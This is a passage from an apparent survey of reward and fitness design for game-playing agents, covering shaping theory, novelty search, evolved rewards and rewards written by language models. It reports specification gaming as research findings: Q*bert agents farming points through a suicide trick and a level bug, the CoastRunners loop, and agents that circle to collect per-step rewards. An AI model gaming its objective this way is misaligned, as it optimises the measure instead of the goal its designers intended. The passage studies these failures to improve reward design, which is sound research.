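The effect of the spatial layer is just as hard to measure. *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999) describes an evolved network rated 1,750. By the standard rating formula, the later network, which added the spatial layer, should score about 85% against it. But the two networks came from separate runs that weren't designed to isolate the layer's effect.

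Programs with far more human knowledge still played better checkers. Chinook, the strongest program at the time, was rated 2,814, while the best human players were in the high 2,600s. Its designers chose its features and tuned their weights by hand, but it also had a library of grandmaster games and perfect information about every position with eight or fewer pieces. Its stronger play therefore doesn't show that hand-made features were better than evolved ones.

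### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Tesauro doubted that his approach would transfer easily to chess and Go. The value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it than in backgammon, so a program that judges positions by a weighted sum of the raw board might play worse than a beginner. He thought learning could be severely limited unless designers found a better way to encode the board.

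DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used hand-designed inputs. Its policy network received 48 numbers for each point on the board. Besides the positions of the stones, these included the number of stones a move would capture and the number of liberties each group had. Liberties are the empty points next to a group, and a group with none left is captured. Other inputs indicated whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a long forced chase. The network first learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play.

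In 2017, AlphaGo Zero followed with 17 input numbers per point, which encoded the positions of each side's stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. The history matters because Go forbids some repeated positions. The program also learned without human games, using a search during training to find better moves than its network would produce alone. It beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

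That result shows that very strong play doesn't require hand-made features, but it doesn't show that they had weakened AlphaGo's play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a different training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same design and method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero network beat it by 89 games to 11. This still doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the human games. The features were added to the board position, so a large enough network could have learned to ignore them. Early imitation of human games seems more likely to have limited play, since it determines which moves the agent tries first.

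AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its chess inputs included castling rights and whether a position had occurred before. Its designers still supplied human knowledge by giving it the exact rules, which it used to search ahead, and a network whose layout matched the board, much like Blondie24's spatial layer.

### OpenAI Five's inputs

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at every decision, most of them about individual units. They included the position, health over the last 16 steps and attack strength of up to 189 heroes, buildings and other units. The numbers came from the game's programming interface because Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times as much computation.

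This encoding replaced the screen, so it could have omitted something that mattered. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it left out small pieces of information available to human players. But the agent received all its information at once, while a person has to click through menus and move around the map. The software also rescaled each number by its usual spread and capped it at five standard deviations from the average, which made all values beyond that point look the same.

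Some inputs were derived features, such as the distance from the agent's hero to each unit, or the time until a projectile would hit. Where the screen didn't show a quantity directly, human-written code estimated it from what was visible. Berner and colleagues didn't test training without the features that differed between the five heroes, and say these features may have been unnecessary. A few other inputs were left over from a version of the game with one hero per side. One appeared twice, because the tools for changing the network during training could add inputs but not remove them. The agent still beat the world champions, so these extra inputs can't have done much harm.

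### Decisions that OpenAI Five didn't make

Human-written code bought items for OpenAI Five's heroes, selected which abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier that delivers items. Each hero's main purchases followed a fixed order.

Unlike an added input, a script that makes decisions for the agent rules out some policies. If two games call for different items and the script buys the same ones in both, the agent can only learn to play as well as possible with those items. During training, the code randomly changed the shopping lists so that the agent would also learn to play against opponents with other items. The agent received the next planned purchase as an input, so it could adapt its play to the list, though it couldn't change the list.

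For this reason, Berner and colleagues say that moving a decision from the script to the agent raises the agent's "potential skill cap". They believed the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but saw no need to remove them once it had reached superhuman level. The scripts may not have been what limited it by then. A second agent, which they trained from scratch, won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It used the final version of the environment, so presumably it had the same scripts, and there was still plenty of room to improve without removing them.

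Giving the agent control of a decision also had risks. Berner and colleagues found that the agent sometimes learned very quickly never to use a new action. It then could not discover the rare situations where the action helped, and could fail to learn, or even unlearn, other parts of the game that depended on that action.

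## Fitness functions in evolutionary game experiments

An evolutionary algorithm selects agents by their total reward for the whole game, so rewards that cancel out by the end cannot help it. Designers of evolutionary experiments have therefore had to change the score that determines which agents survive.

### One generation

An evolutionary experiment can search the 16 corridor policies that fix one direction for each cell. In each generation, every agent plays, and the program totals the scores, copies the agents with the highest totals, and reverses one direction at random in each copy. An agent with the directions right, right, left, right walks to cell 2, then moves between cells 1 and 2 for the rest of the game. A copy of this agent has a one-in-four chance of becoming the winning policy. But if only wins count, the program is no more likely to copy it than an agent that always goes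 left.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, ran a similar cycle on Atari games with a network of about 1.7 million parameters. In each generation, the program makes 798 versions of the current network by adding random noise to its parameters. Each version plays one game of up to 25,000 decisions. The program sorts the versions by score, discards all but the best 50, and combines those into the next network. The version in place i gets a weight proportional to

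log(50.5) − log(i)

The best version therefore has about 8.2% of the total weight, and the 50th has about 0.02%. A generation involves up to 20 million decisions, but the algorithm reduces them to 798 totals and uses only the order of those totals.

### Why potential-based rewards don't help selection

If the potential is 0 at the end, the shaping rewards telescope and lower each agent's total by the potential of its starting state. Agents that start in the same state therefore have the same differences between their totals as they would without shaping, so the program copies the same agents.

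For example, if each corridor game ends after four moves, an agent has just enough time to win. One agent pushes against the wall three times, then steps right and ends in cell 1. Another pushes twice and ends in cell 2, and a third pushes once and ends in cell 3. The potential is again 0.25 times the cell number, except at the goal, where it is 0.

| Final cell | Reward for winning only | With shaping, potential 0 when time runs out | With shaping, potential kept when time runs out | Furthest cell reached |
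|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.164 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.328 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.492 | 3 |
| 4 (wins) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 4 |

The agent that ends in cell 3 receives shaping rewards of 0, 0.225, 0.2 and −0.5. A reinforcement learner could learn from the second and third rewards, but the discounted sum of all four is 0. The three losing agents tie with or without shaping, whereas ranking them by the furthest cell reached gives a useful order.

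This is a derivation, not an experimental result, but several papers state most of it. Müller and Kudenko write that potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies' returns, and Bahrpeyma writes that it adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. *EvIL* (2024), a paper on imitation learning with evolution strategies, uses undiscounted rewards and a final step that returns to the starting potential, so shaping leaves each policy's total reward unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) comes closest to the corridor example. It notes that with a final potential of 0, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so an agent can't tell from its returns how close it came. Extending the argument to evolution requires only one more premise, that selection depends only on total rewards.

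A similar result holds for some measures of reinforcement learning. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses agents that mostly take the action they estimate to be best and sometimes take a random one. For agents that learn from a table, its measure of how easily they can find improvements depends on the rewards only through the policies' returns, so shaping doesn't change it. The paper notes that this may seem surprising, since shaping works well in practice. A measure based only on returns leaves out the information that shaping gives at individual steps.

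In some evolutionary set-ups, a potential-based reward does affect selection, but unhelpfully. If each agent starts in a random cell, an agent that starts in cell 3 gets 0.75 less than one that starts in cell 0, whatever either of them does. The ranking can also go wrong if the designer computes the shaping reward with γ = 0.9 but adds up the scores without discounting, as evolutionary experiments often do. The three losers then have totals of 0, −0.025 and −0.075, so the agent that got furthest ranks last.

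Shaping could still help evolution indirectly if the agents also learn from individual rewards while they play. A shaping reward could then change what they learn and how well they play later in the game.

### What a helpful fitness function has to change

To help through fitness, an intermediate reward must therefore change the ranking of policies, which potential-based rewards are designed to preserve. One way to change it is to keep the ordinary potential when time runs out, as in the fourth column of the table. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* considers relaxing the guarantee of an unchanged policy in this way to get a larger effect on learning speed. In the corridor, the winner still ranks first with a potential of 0.25 per cell, but with 0.4 per cell, the agent that stops in cell 3 scores a total of 0.787, above the winner's 0.729.

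Scoring agents by the furthest cell they reach can favour the wrong agent when results vary between games, even though the highest possible score still requires a win. An agent that always stops in cell 3 scores 3. An agent that wins 60% of its games, scoring 4 for each win, and gets stuck in cell 0 in the rest averages 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the program would rank it below the agent that never wins.

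The program can avoid this by ranking agents by their measured win rates and using the furthest cell only to break ties. Skalse and colleagues' result on random policies implies that no single reward per step can order all policies this way, but an evolutionary algorithm needs only an order. Agents that have never won are all tied, so the furthest cell alone determines their ranking, and in a hard game they may make up the whole population for a long time. If the furthest cell is a misleading measure of progress, selection can then favour agents that are no closer to becoming winners.

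### Mazes where getting closer is a mistake

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built mazes to show how this happens. A neural network steers a simulated robot from a starting point towards a goal within a fixed time. It receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four further inputs indicate the direction of the goal. The fitness function was

f = b − d

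where d is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the run, and b is a constant that keeps fitness positive. This is the term that the theorem on potential-based rewards requires designers to remove. If the potential is −d, the rewards are undiscounted and the designer doesn't set the final potential to 0, the shaping rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. They then rank the robots exactly as f does.

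The fitness function has the right optimum, since a robot scores highest by ending at the goal. But both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the harder maze, the search has to pass through networks with much lower fitness before finding one that succeeds. A robot that follows the first part of the correct route and then stops may end further from the goal than one that drives into a dead end. Selection then removes the first robot's network, although it needed only a few more changes to succeed. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive.

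Lehman and Stanley compared it with novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects robots for ending up somewhere new. The program keeps an archive of unusual results from earlier in the run. The novelty of a robot that ends at point x is its average distance from the k nearest end points in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the ith nearest of these points. Robots that end in a crowded dead end get low scores, even if the dead end is close to the goal. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

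Both methods used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections as it evolves them. The researchers also tested NEAT with random selection and ran each method 40 times on each maze.

| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
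| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, selecting robots that got closer to the goal was no better than selecting them at random. The paper reports three successes for distance to goal and, in a later passage, four, but the conclusion is the same either way. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of variety.

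Novelty search still depends on the designer's knowledge. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they ended up, which suits a task where the goal is a place. When they instead compared robots by their distance to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and one on the correct route can be equally far from the goal, so once the search has found the first, it scores the second as less novel.

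The amount of detail mattered less. Recording each robot's position 200 times during a run didn't make the search significantly worse. With a four-by-four grid that distinguished only 16 end points, the search took about three times as long, but it was still far more successful than selection by distance.

The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search by limiting how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could keep finding new places outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and search based on distance to the goal succeeded in 2, which isn't a significant difference. In a large game with endless trivial variations, a designer would probably need to define novelty narrowly to avoid the same problem.

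Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, where a fitness function based on distance can favour robots that fall forwards over ones that have begun to step. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. They caution against concluding that novelty search is always better, since it doesn't refine a solution once it has found one. They suggest passing its best results to a search that uses the objective.

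### Starting with easier tasks

Another remedy, called incremental evolution, keeps the fitness function unchanged and makes the game easier at first. In the corridor, the designer could start every agent in cell 3, then cell 2, and so on back to cell 0, counting only wins throughout. Of the 16 policies, 8 win from cell 3, 4 from cell 2, 2 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 0. Any policy that wins at one stage needs at most one change to win at the next. In a corridor with 20 cells before the goal, a random policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning from the start, but the staged search still needs at most one change per stage.

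Lehman and Stanley cite the example of Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), who evolved networks for a simulated predator that had to catch moving prey. They observed that evolution on a difficult task often settles on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, that help a little but don't work in new situations. They began with an easier version of the chase and made it harder in steps. At each step, they evolved modifications to the best network so far, which allowed a population with little remaining variety to adapt to the new task. This produced more effective and more general behaviour than evolving the predator directly on the full task.

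The last stage is the real game, so the designer's help doesn't have to remain in the final fitness function. That help can still affect which policy evolution finds, because an early stage may favour a habit that is hard to change. For example, a predator can catch prey that stands still by walking straight towards it, but may have to cut off prey that moves. Lehman and Stanley also object that designers need detailed knowledge of a task to divide it into stages, and that the right intermediate steps towards an ambitious goal may be unknown. This objection applies less to the corridor, where the designer only has to move the starting point closer to the goal.

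In NERO, a video game that Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen described in 2005, a human player chooses the stages of training for a team of simulated robots. The player sets up exercises and moves sliders that determine how much each behaviour adds to or subtracts from a robot's fitness. Evolution continues while the player watches, so the player can adjust the exercises and sliders as a bad habit develops. But the fitness at any moment is still a weighted sum, so if the player gives a high weight to approaching enemies, robots that stand next to an enemy and never hit it may outscore robots that shoot well from a distance.

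### Teaching by example in Legion II

Sometimes the designer wants a style of play that is hard to score. Bryant and Miikkulainen argue in *Acquiring Visibly Intelligent Behavior with Example-Guided Neuroevolution* that video game characters have to behave believably, even if this makes them play less well. Writing a reward function for believable behaviour may be as hard as programming the behaviour directly.

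In the game Legion II, five Roman legions defend cities and farms against barbarian warbands. Cities are worth the most to pillagers, so each one needs a garrison, while the remaining legions should roam the countryside. One network controls all the legions, each from its own point of view, so a legion must infer its role from its surroundings.

The network has 39 hand-designed inputs that describe nearby cities, barbarians and other legions. For objects beyond the neighbouring cells, the program divides the map into six directions and adds up 1/d for each kind of object in each direction, where d is the distance to the object. One warband at distance 2 therefore gives the same input, 0.5, as two at distance 4. Bryant and Miikkulainen accept this ambiguity because the input still works as a general measure of threat or opportunity.

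The evolutionary algorithm keeps a separate population for each of the network's 17 neurons and builds a network by picking one neuron at random from each population. After the game, all 17 neurons receive the network's score, so a good neuron can get a low score because of bad partners. This is a credit assignment problem too, but over the parts of the network instead of the moves in the game. To reduce the noise, the program tests every neuron three times per generation with different partners and averages the results.

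To teach a style of play, a person played 12 games under each of two rules. The first rule forbade garrisons to leave their cities, and the second let them move one cell away under certain conditions. Each game produced 1,000 example moves, and the researchers set aside one game per rule for testing. Whenever the program tested a network, it also adjusted the network's weights to match a random sample of the person's moves and saved the adjusted weights for the next generation. The researchers report that after 5,000 generations, the networks had learned the rules behind the moves instead of just copying the examples.

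The examples change how networks vary between generations, so they can guide evolution without adding points to the fitness function. But they don't preserve the best policy for the game's score. A garrison that follows a rule never to leave its city may miss a chance to disperse a nearby warband. For Bryant and Miikkulainen that isn't necessarily an error, because the behaviour they want includes following the rule.

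### Two ways to exploit Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved networks to play eight Atari games, using the score each game displays as the measure of fitness and adding no intermediate goals of their own. As in CoastRunners, this score is a sum of intermediate rewards that the game's makers designed for human players.

In *Q\*bert*, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level while enemies give chase. One evolved agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

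This exploit depended on how the researchers defined an episode. They let the game continue after the agent lost a life so that evolution could find strategies that span several lives. If they had stopped counting points at the first death, the agent would probably have gained nothing from jumping, since the enemy died after the agent did.

The other exploit used a bug in the game. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before it ran out of time. It did this in only 8 of 30 test games and scored low in the other 22. Its average score was 263,242, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

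Both agents did well if the true objective is the highest possible score, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the scores as unprecedented, but both failed if the objective is to complete levels. Evolution was not necessarily more likely to produce such exploits than reinforcement learning, which led the boat in CoastRunners to a similar loop. But the choice of score did affect which strategies evolved. Some reinforcement learning programs reduce all large rewards to the same size. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't, and they suggest that this led their agents to pursue large rewards, sometimes instead of the main objective. In *Alien*, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appeared and killed them for points.

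The same method also got stuck on simple strategies. In *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine with limited oxygen, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died when its oxygen ran out. This strategy scored much higher than random play, so small changes rarely led to anything better. An unaltered score can therefore be both easy to exploit and deceptive, depending on the game.

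### Keeping the objectives apart

In the corridor example, one agent never won but always reached cell 3, and another won 60% of its games but otherwise stayed in cell 0. The program can keep wins and progress as separate scores instead of combining them into one total. It then removes an agent only if another agent dominates it, meaning that the other agent is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

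| Agent | Wins | Average furthest cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops in cell 3 | 0% | 3 | Kept |
| Wins 60%, otherwise stays in cell 0 | 60% | 2.4 | Kept |
| Always stops in cell 2 | 0% | 2 | Removed |

This rule protects the true objective because an agent with the highest win rate can lose its place only to one that wins equally often and does better on another objective. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many cells of progress are worth one win. However, if there are many objectives, few agents dominate any others, so selection becomes weak.

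Lehman and Stanley point out that methods with several objectives can also suffer from deception, and that splitting a problem into more objectives can make it harder or easier. The main benefit of having several objectives is that a population that stops improving on one may still improve on another. They describe how Mouret (2009) used novelty as a separate objective alongside fitness in the maze task. Searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with fitness found more exact ones.

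With any of these methods, the last stage can select on the true objective alone. In the corridor, this works well after selection by the furthest cell reached. An agent that turns back in cell 3 scores 0 once only wins count, but one change in four makes it a winner. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a population stuck in a dead end would gain little from such a stage, because all its robots would score 0 and small changes would rarely produce one that reached the goal. In *Q\*bert*, the researchers would first have to define the true objective, such as levels completed, because selecting on the game's score would keep both exploits.

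Selecting on wins also takes many games, because each game gives only one of two results. Suppose one agent wins 60% of its games and another wins 50%. If each plays a single game, the better agent comes out ahead 30% of the time and the worse one 20%, and they tie the other 50%. If each plays 100 games, the better agent comes out ahead about 91% of the time. Bryant and Miikkulainen guarded against lucky results when they chose their final network. After each generation, their program tested the most promising network on a separate set of games and saved it only if it did better there than those from earlier generations.

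## Reward functions found by evolution and by language models

If no agent in a population wins a hard game, a search that counts only wins has no basis for choosing among them. If the agents also learn while they play, the search can vary the reward they learn from, while reinforcement learning trains their policies. In an inner loop, each agent learns step by step from a candidate reward. In an outer loop, a program measures how well each trained agent does on the true objective, keeps the rewards whose agents did best, and varies them.

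For example, suppose the candidate rewards in the corridor are the prize alone and the prize plus a bonus of 0.2 or 0.3 for every move to the right. The table gives the true return, at γ = 0.9, of two agents that have learned the best policy for each candidate. One agent discounts at 0.9. The other, short-sighted agent considers only its next reward (γ = 0) and moves at random when both moves have the same reward.

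| Candidate reward | Agent with γ = 0.9 | Short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prize only | 0.729 | 0.386 |
| Prize and 0.2 per right move | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Prize and 0.3 per right move | 0 | 0.729 |

The outer loop would discard the bonus of 0.3 for the first agent and keep it for the second. Nobody has to calculate the break-even bonus or check whether the reward comes from a potential, because the outer loop selects rewards by the trained agent's results. Rewards that cancel over an episode can't affect selection on totals, but they can help here because the inner learner uses them before they cancel.

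Each candidate reward function needs at least one training run. A search with ten candidates in each of ten generations, and three runs per candidate to average out luck, needs 300 runs. That is feasible in a small maze but not for a system like OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months.

### Inherited rewards and the Hungry–Thirsty game

Ackley and Littman built an early system for evolving reward functions in 1991. Each agent inherited two neural networks, as *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes. One network turned the agent's situation into a reward and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from that reward. Mutation changed the inherited reward network between generations, so evolution could improve what the agents learned from as well as how they behaved at birth.

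In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto generalized this into the problem of finding the reward that gives a learner the highest average fitness, by a given measure, across a range of environments. They tried every reward on a grid of possible values. In their best-known test, the Hungry–Thirsty game, the agent scores for each step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) describes the layout as a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both move to new corners for the next agent's lifetime.

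An agent rewarded only for not being hungry gets no credit for finding water until it has also found food. The search favoured rewards that also depended on thirst, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. It could do so because drinking helps in every version of the game, whereas a fixed route to the water would help in only some.

This is consistent with the theorem on potential-based rewards, which compares only the best policies under two rewards. Fitness in the Hungry–Thirsty game covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so a reward that speeds up learning can lead to higher fitness even if its best policy is slightly worse. For the short-sighted corridor agent, with γ = 0, a potential-based reward is just −Φ(s), which is the same for both moves and can't help the agent choose. To help, the designer has to change which policy is best at γ = 0.

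Dabney and Barto replaced the exhaustive search by calculating how small changes to the reward would affect an agent's fitness over its life. Their method started from random negative rewards and took over 100 lifetimes, and minutes of computing, to find a reward almost as good as the one from the exhaustive search. A simple reward for relieving hunger, with a penalty of 0.1 everywhere else, also did well, so their retest is not strong evidence that rewarding thirst was necessary.

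Another experiment, in a separate three-room maze, tested the mistake discussed earlier of rewarding an agent with the optimal values themselves. The agent settled into a loop away from the goal and did no better than one given random negative rewards. Using the same values as a potential worked well.

### Capture the Flag

In the largest game experiment with evolved rewards, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base. Each game takes place on a randomly generated map, and each player makes 4,500 decisions per game.

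The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own table w of rewards for these events. If ρₜ is the event at step t, the two loops maximise

inner: E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

outer: the probability that the agent's team wins

The researchers trained 30 agents at once, in games with and against each other. From time to time, the program compared one agent with another. If the first agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger agent's network, reward table and learning settings. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

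Because the copy included the network, the search never had to restart training, so it needed 30 parallel runs instead of 30 new runs per generation. But an agent's win rate then depends on all the rewards that it and its predecessors trained on, so the search can only test whether a reward table helps at that stage of training, not whether it would work from the beginning.

That may be an advantage, since the most useful reward can change as the agent improves. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team doubled. Designers of other systems had to plan such changes by hand.

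Jaderberg and colleagues compared their agent, FTW, with agents trained by self-play on fixed rewards. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Those rewarded with the game's ordinary points improved but levelled off below strong human players. FTW became much better than strong human players, and two FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two human players.

The win-only agent failed, whereas the small Dota 2 agent learned from wins alone. Draws probably explain part of the difference. Two teams that move at random will rarely capture a flag, so most of their games end 0–0 and give a reward of 0.

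It is harder to judge how much of FTW's lead came from the evolved rewards, because FTW also trained in a population, evolved its learning settings and used a network with two speeds of memory. The researchers tested a population with fixed rewards, and FTW without the two-speed memory, and the full combination did best. But those two versions differ from each other in more than their rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the evolved rewards.

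### Winning, losing and long rallies in Pong

Muszyński and colleagues used a much smaller set of reward functions, so that they could train an agent on every one. Their agent controlled the right-hand paddle in Pong. They divided the screen into three areas: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. Each function assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each area, which gives eight possible functions, and on each step the agent received the reward for the area the ball was in. Each function can be written as three digits, one for each area in that order, so the function 100 gives a reward of 1 whenever the ball is behind the opponent's paddle and 0 otherwise.

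They ran the search for three goals: scoring points, losing points and keeping the ball in play. After every million training steps, they tested each agent for 100,000 steps and removed the worst-performing reward for each goal. The table gives averages over eight tests, from 2 million to 9 million training steps, for the three winning rewards and some comparisons.

| Reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
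|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (chosen for winning) | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 000 (chosen for losing) | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 110 (chosen for long rallies) | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 1 for each point scored, otherwise 0 | 361 | 560 | 112 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 |

When the goal was to lose, the search chose to give the agent no reward. An agent without rewards learns nothing, but this one lost more points than random play, probably because it kept repeating one movement and left the paddle at the edge of the screen. Since an agent can lose through nearly any failure to learn, success on this goal is not evidence that a reward taught it anything.

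The search selected 110 for long rallies, but the scores are weak evidence that it is better than 010. The selection looks surprising because 110 also rewards the agent when the ball gets past the opponent. At 8 million steps, when the search made its final selection, 110 led 010 by 253 steps per point to 181. A million steps later, 010 led by 229 to 223. Their averages are almost identical.

Removing the worst reward at each test can also discard a good one after a single bad result. The ordinary reward for scoring a point gave the best average results for winning, but at 3 million steps the agent trained with it was stuck near the bottom of the screen and scored nothing. Muszyński and colleagues calculate that this reward would be eliminated before the final round 39% of the time.

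### Rewards that parents pass on

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) removed the stated objective from the outer loop. Its simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, reproduce and die in a shared world, and all use one policy that keeps learning. Each Ent has its own weights for rewards such as eating, reproducing and collecting coins. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the rewards she has accumulated with the amounts she inherited as normal for her age. If she got more than expected from coins, her offspring get a slightly higher weight for coins, and if she got less, a slightly lower one.

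This rule makes offspring repeat their mother's habits, good or bad. Selection acts only through births. Ents with harmful habits have fewer offspring to inherit their weights.

The Ents started with a reward of 0.3 for each coin, the same as for a unit of food, even though coins were useless. With a supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds, Ents with fixed behaviour spent so much time collecting coins that every population died out. Bailey then raised the supply from 10 coins to 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds of simulated time and let it keep rising.

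| Ents | Populations that survived, slower rise | Populations that survived, faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, changing rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, changing rewards and evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone didn't save the Ents, because it made them better at pursuing a reward that was killing them. In the surviving populations, the coin weight fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. When Bailey made coins beneficial, the weight rose to its maximum of 1. When he made them strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died out before their rewards could adapt.

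The method finds rewards that help a population persist, so it is useful to game designers only if persistence is what they want. Bailey chose the starting rewards by trial and error and included a reward of 1 for reproducing, so the Ents did not have to discover that goal.

### Rewards written by language models

Evolution usually sets a few numbers in a reward function whose form a person has chosen. A language model can instead write the reward function as a program and revise it based on the agent's results. Eureka, one of the first systems of this kind, uses a language model to generate several reward programs, trains an agent on each, and then generates variations on the best one.

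*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) objects that Eureka discards weaker programs too early and needs a formula for measuring success. A designer who could write that formula for a task such as driving well could probably write the reward too. REvolve keeps several separate groups of reward programs and uses GPT-4 to change one part of a program or combine parts of two. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the trained agents and pick the better one. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings and adds a program to its group if its rating is at least the group's average.

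One of their examples shows how combining programs can repair a reward. A reward program for driving added up to 1 for keeping to the target speed and subtracted 1 for a collision, so the two terms cancelled out when a car crashed at exactly that speed. Another program subtracted 100 for a collision. GPT-4 combined the first program's speed reward with the second's larger penalty. Both programs limit the total reward to between −1 and 1, so the larger penalty in effect guarantees the lowest possible reward for a crash.

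Hazra and colleagues report that agents trained on REvolve's rewards outperformed agents trained with other methods in driving, humanoid movement and robotic handling. Human judgments make the search usable where no formula exists for scoring behaviour, but a judge who watches for 40 seconds can't penalise a fault that appears after ten minutes.

### How such rewards fail on sparse tasks

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why reward programs go wrong. The experiments mainly used MiniGrid, a set of small mazes that includes DoorKey, the key-and-door maze in which Forbes and colleagues tested novelty bonuses. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and agents learned from them with PPO.

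Two kinds of failure recurred. In "reward flooding", small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the corridor's bonus for every move. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The other was incorrect use of the game's interface, such as treating the number for "turn left" as a direction of movement. A few programs had bonuses too small to help.

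To repair these faults, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes on each program, then gave the model the success rate, the average reward and a list of common mistakes. High reward with little success triggered a warning about flooding, and low values of both triggered one about weak bonuses. The model could revise its program up to three times before a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

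In one DoorKey run, the first program gave one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. The agent trained with it succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The revisions removed the repeated bonus, raised the one-time bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

The table gives average success rates over ten runs. KeyCorridor is another maze with a locked door, and in LavaGap the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava.

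| Reward | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Written once by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Revised by the model | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, where agents often succeeded without help, the model's rewards made them worse. In some harder mazes, no reward raised success above 1%.

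The revised programs had two advantages over those written once, a list of common mistakes and feedback from training. Wang and colleagues partly separated the effects of the two. When the model got only the numerical results and a request to improve, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but without specific warnings, it was 87.6% and 70.7%. The list therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

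A stricter test supports this: the researchers gave three models the full interface and the list from the start, then compared their first programs with revised versions. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2% to 99.9% in KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Haiku did at least as well, on average, when the system wrote two programs, kept the better one and tried two variations on it. When a model has a good description of the game, revision may offer little advantage over ordinary search.

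### When the search fits its own measure

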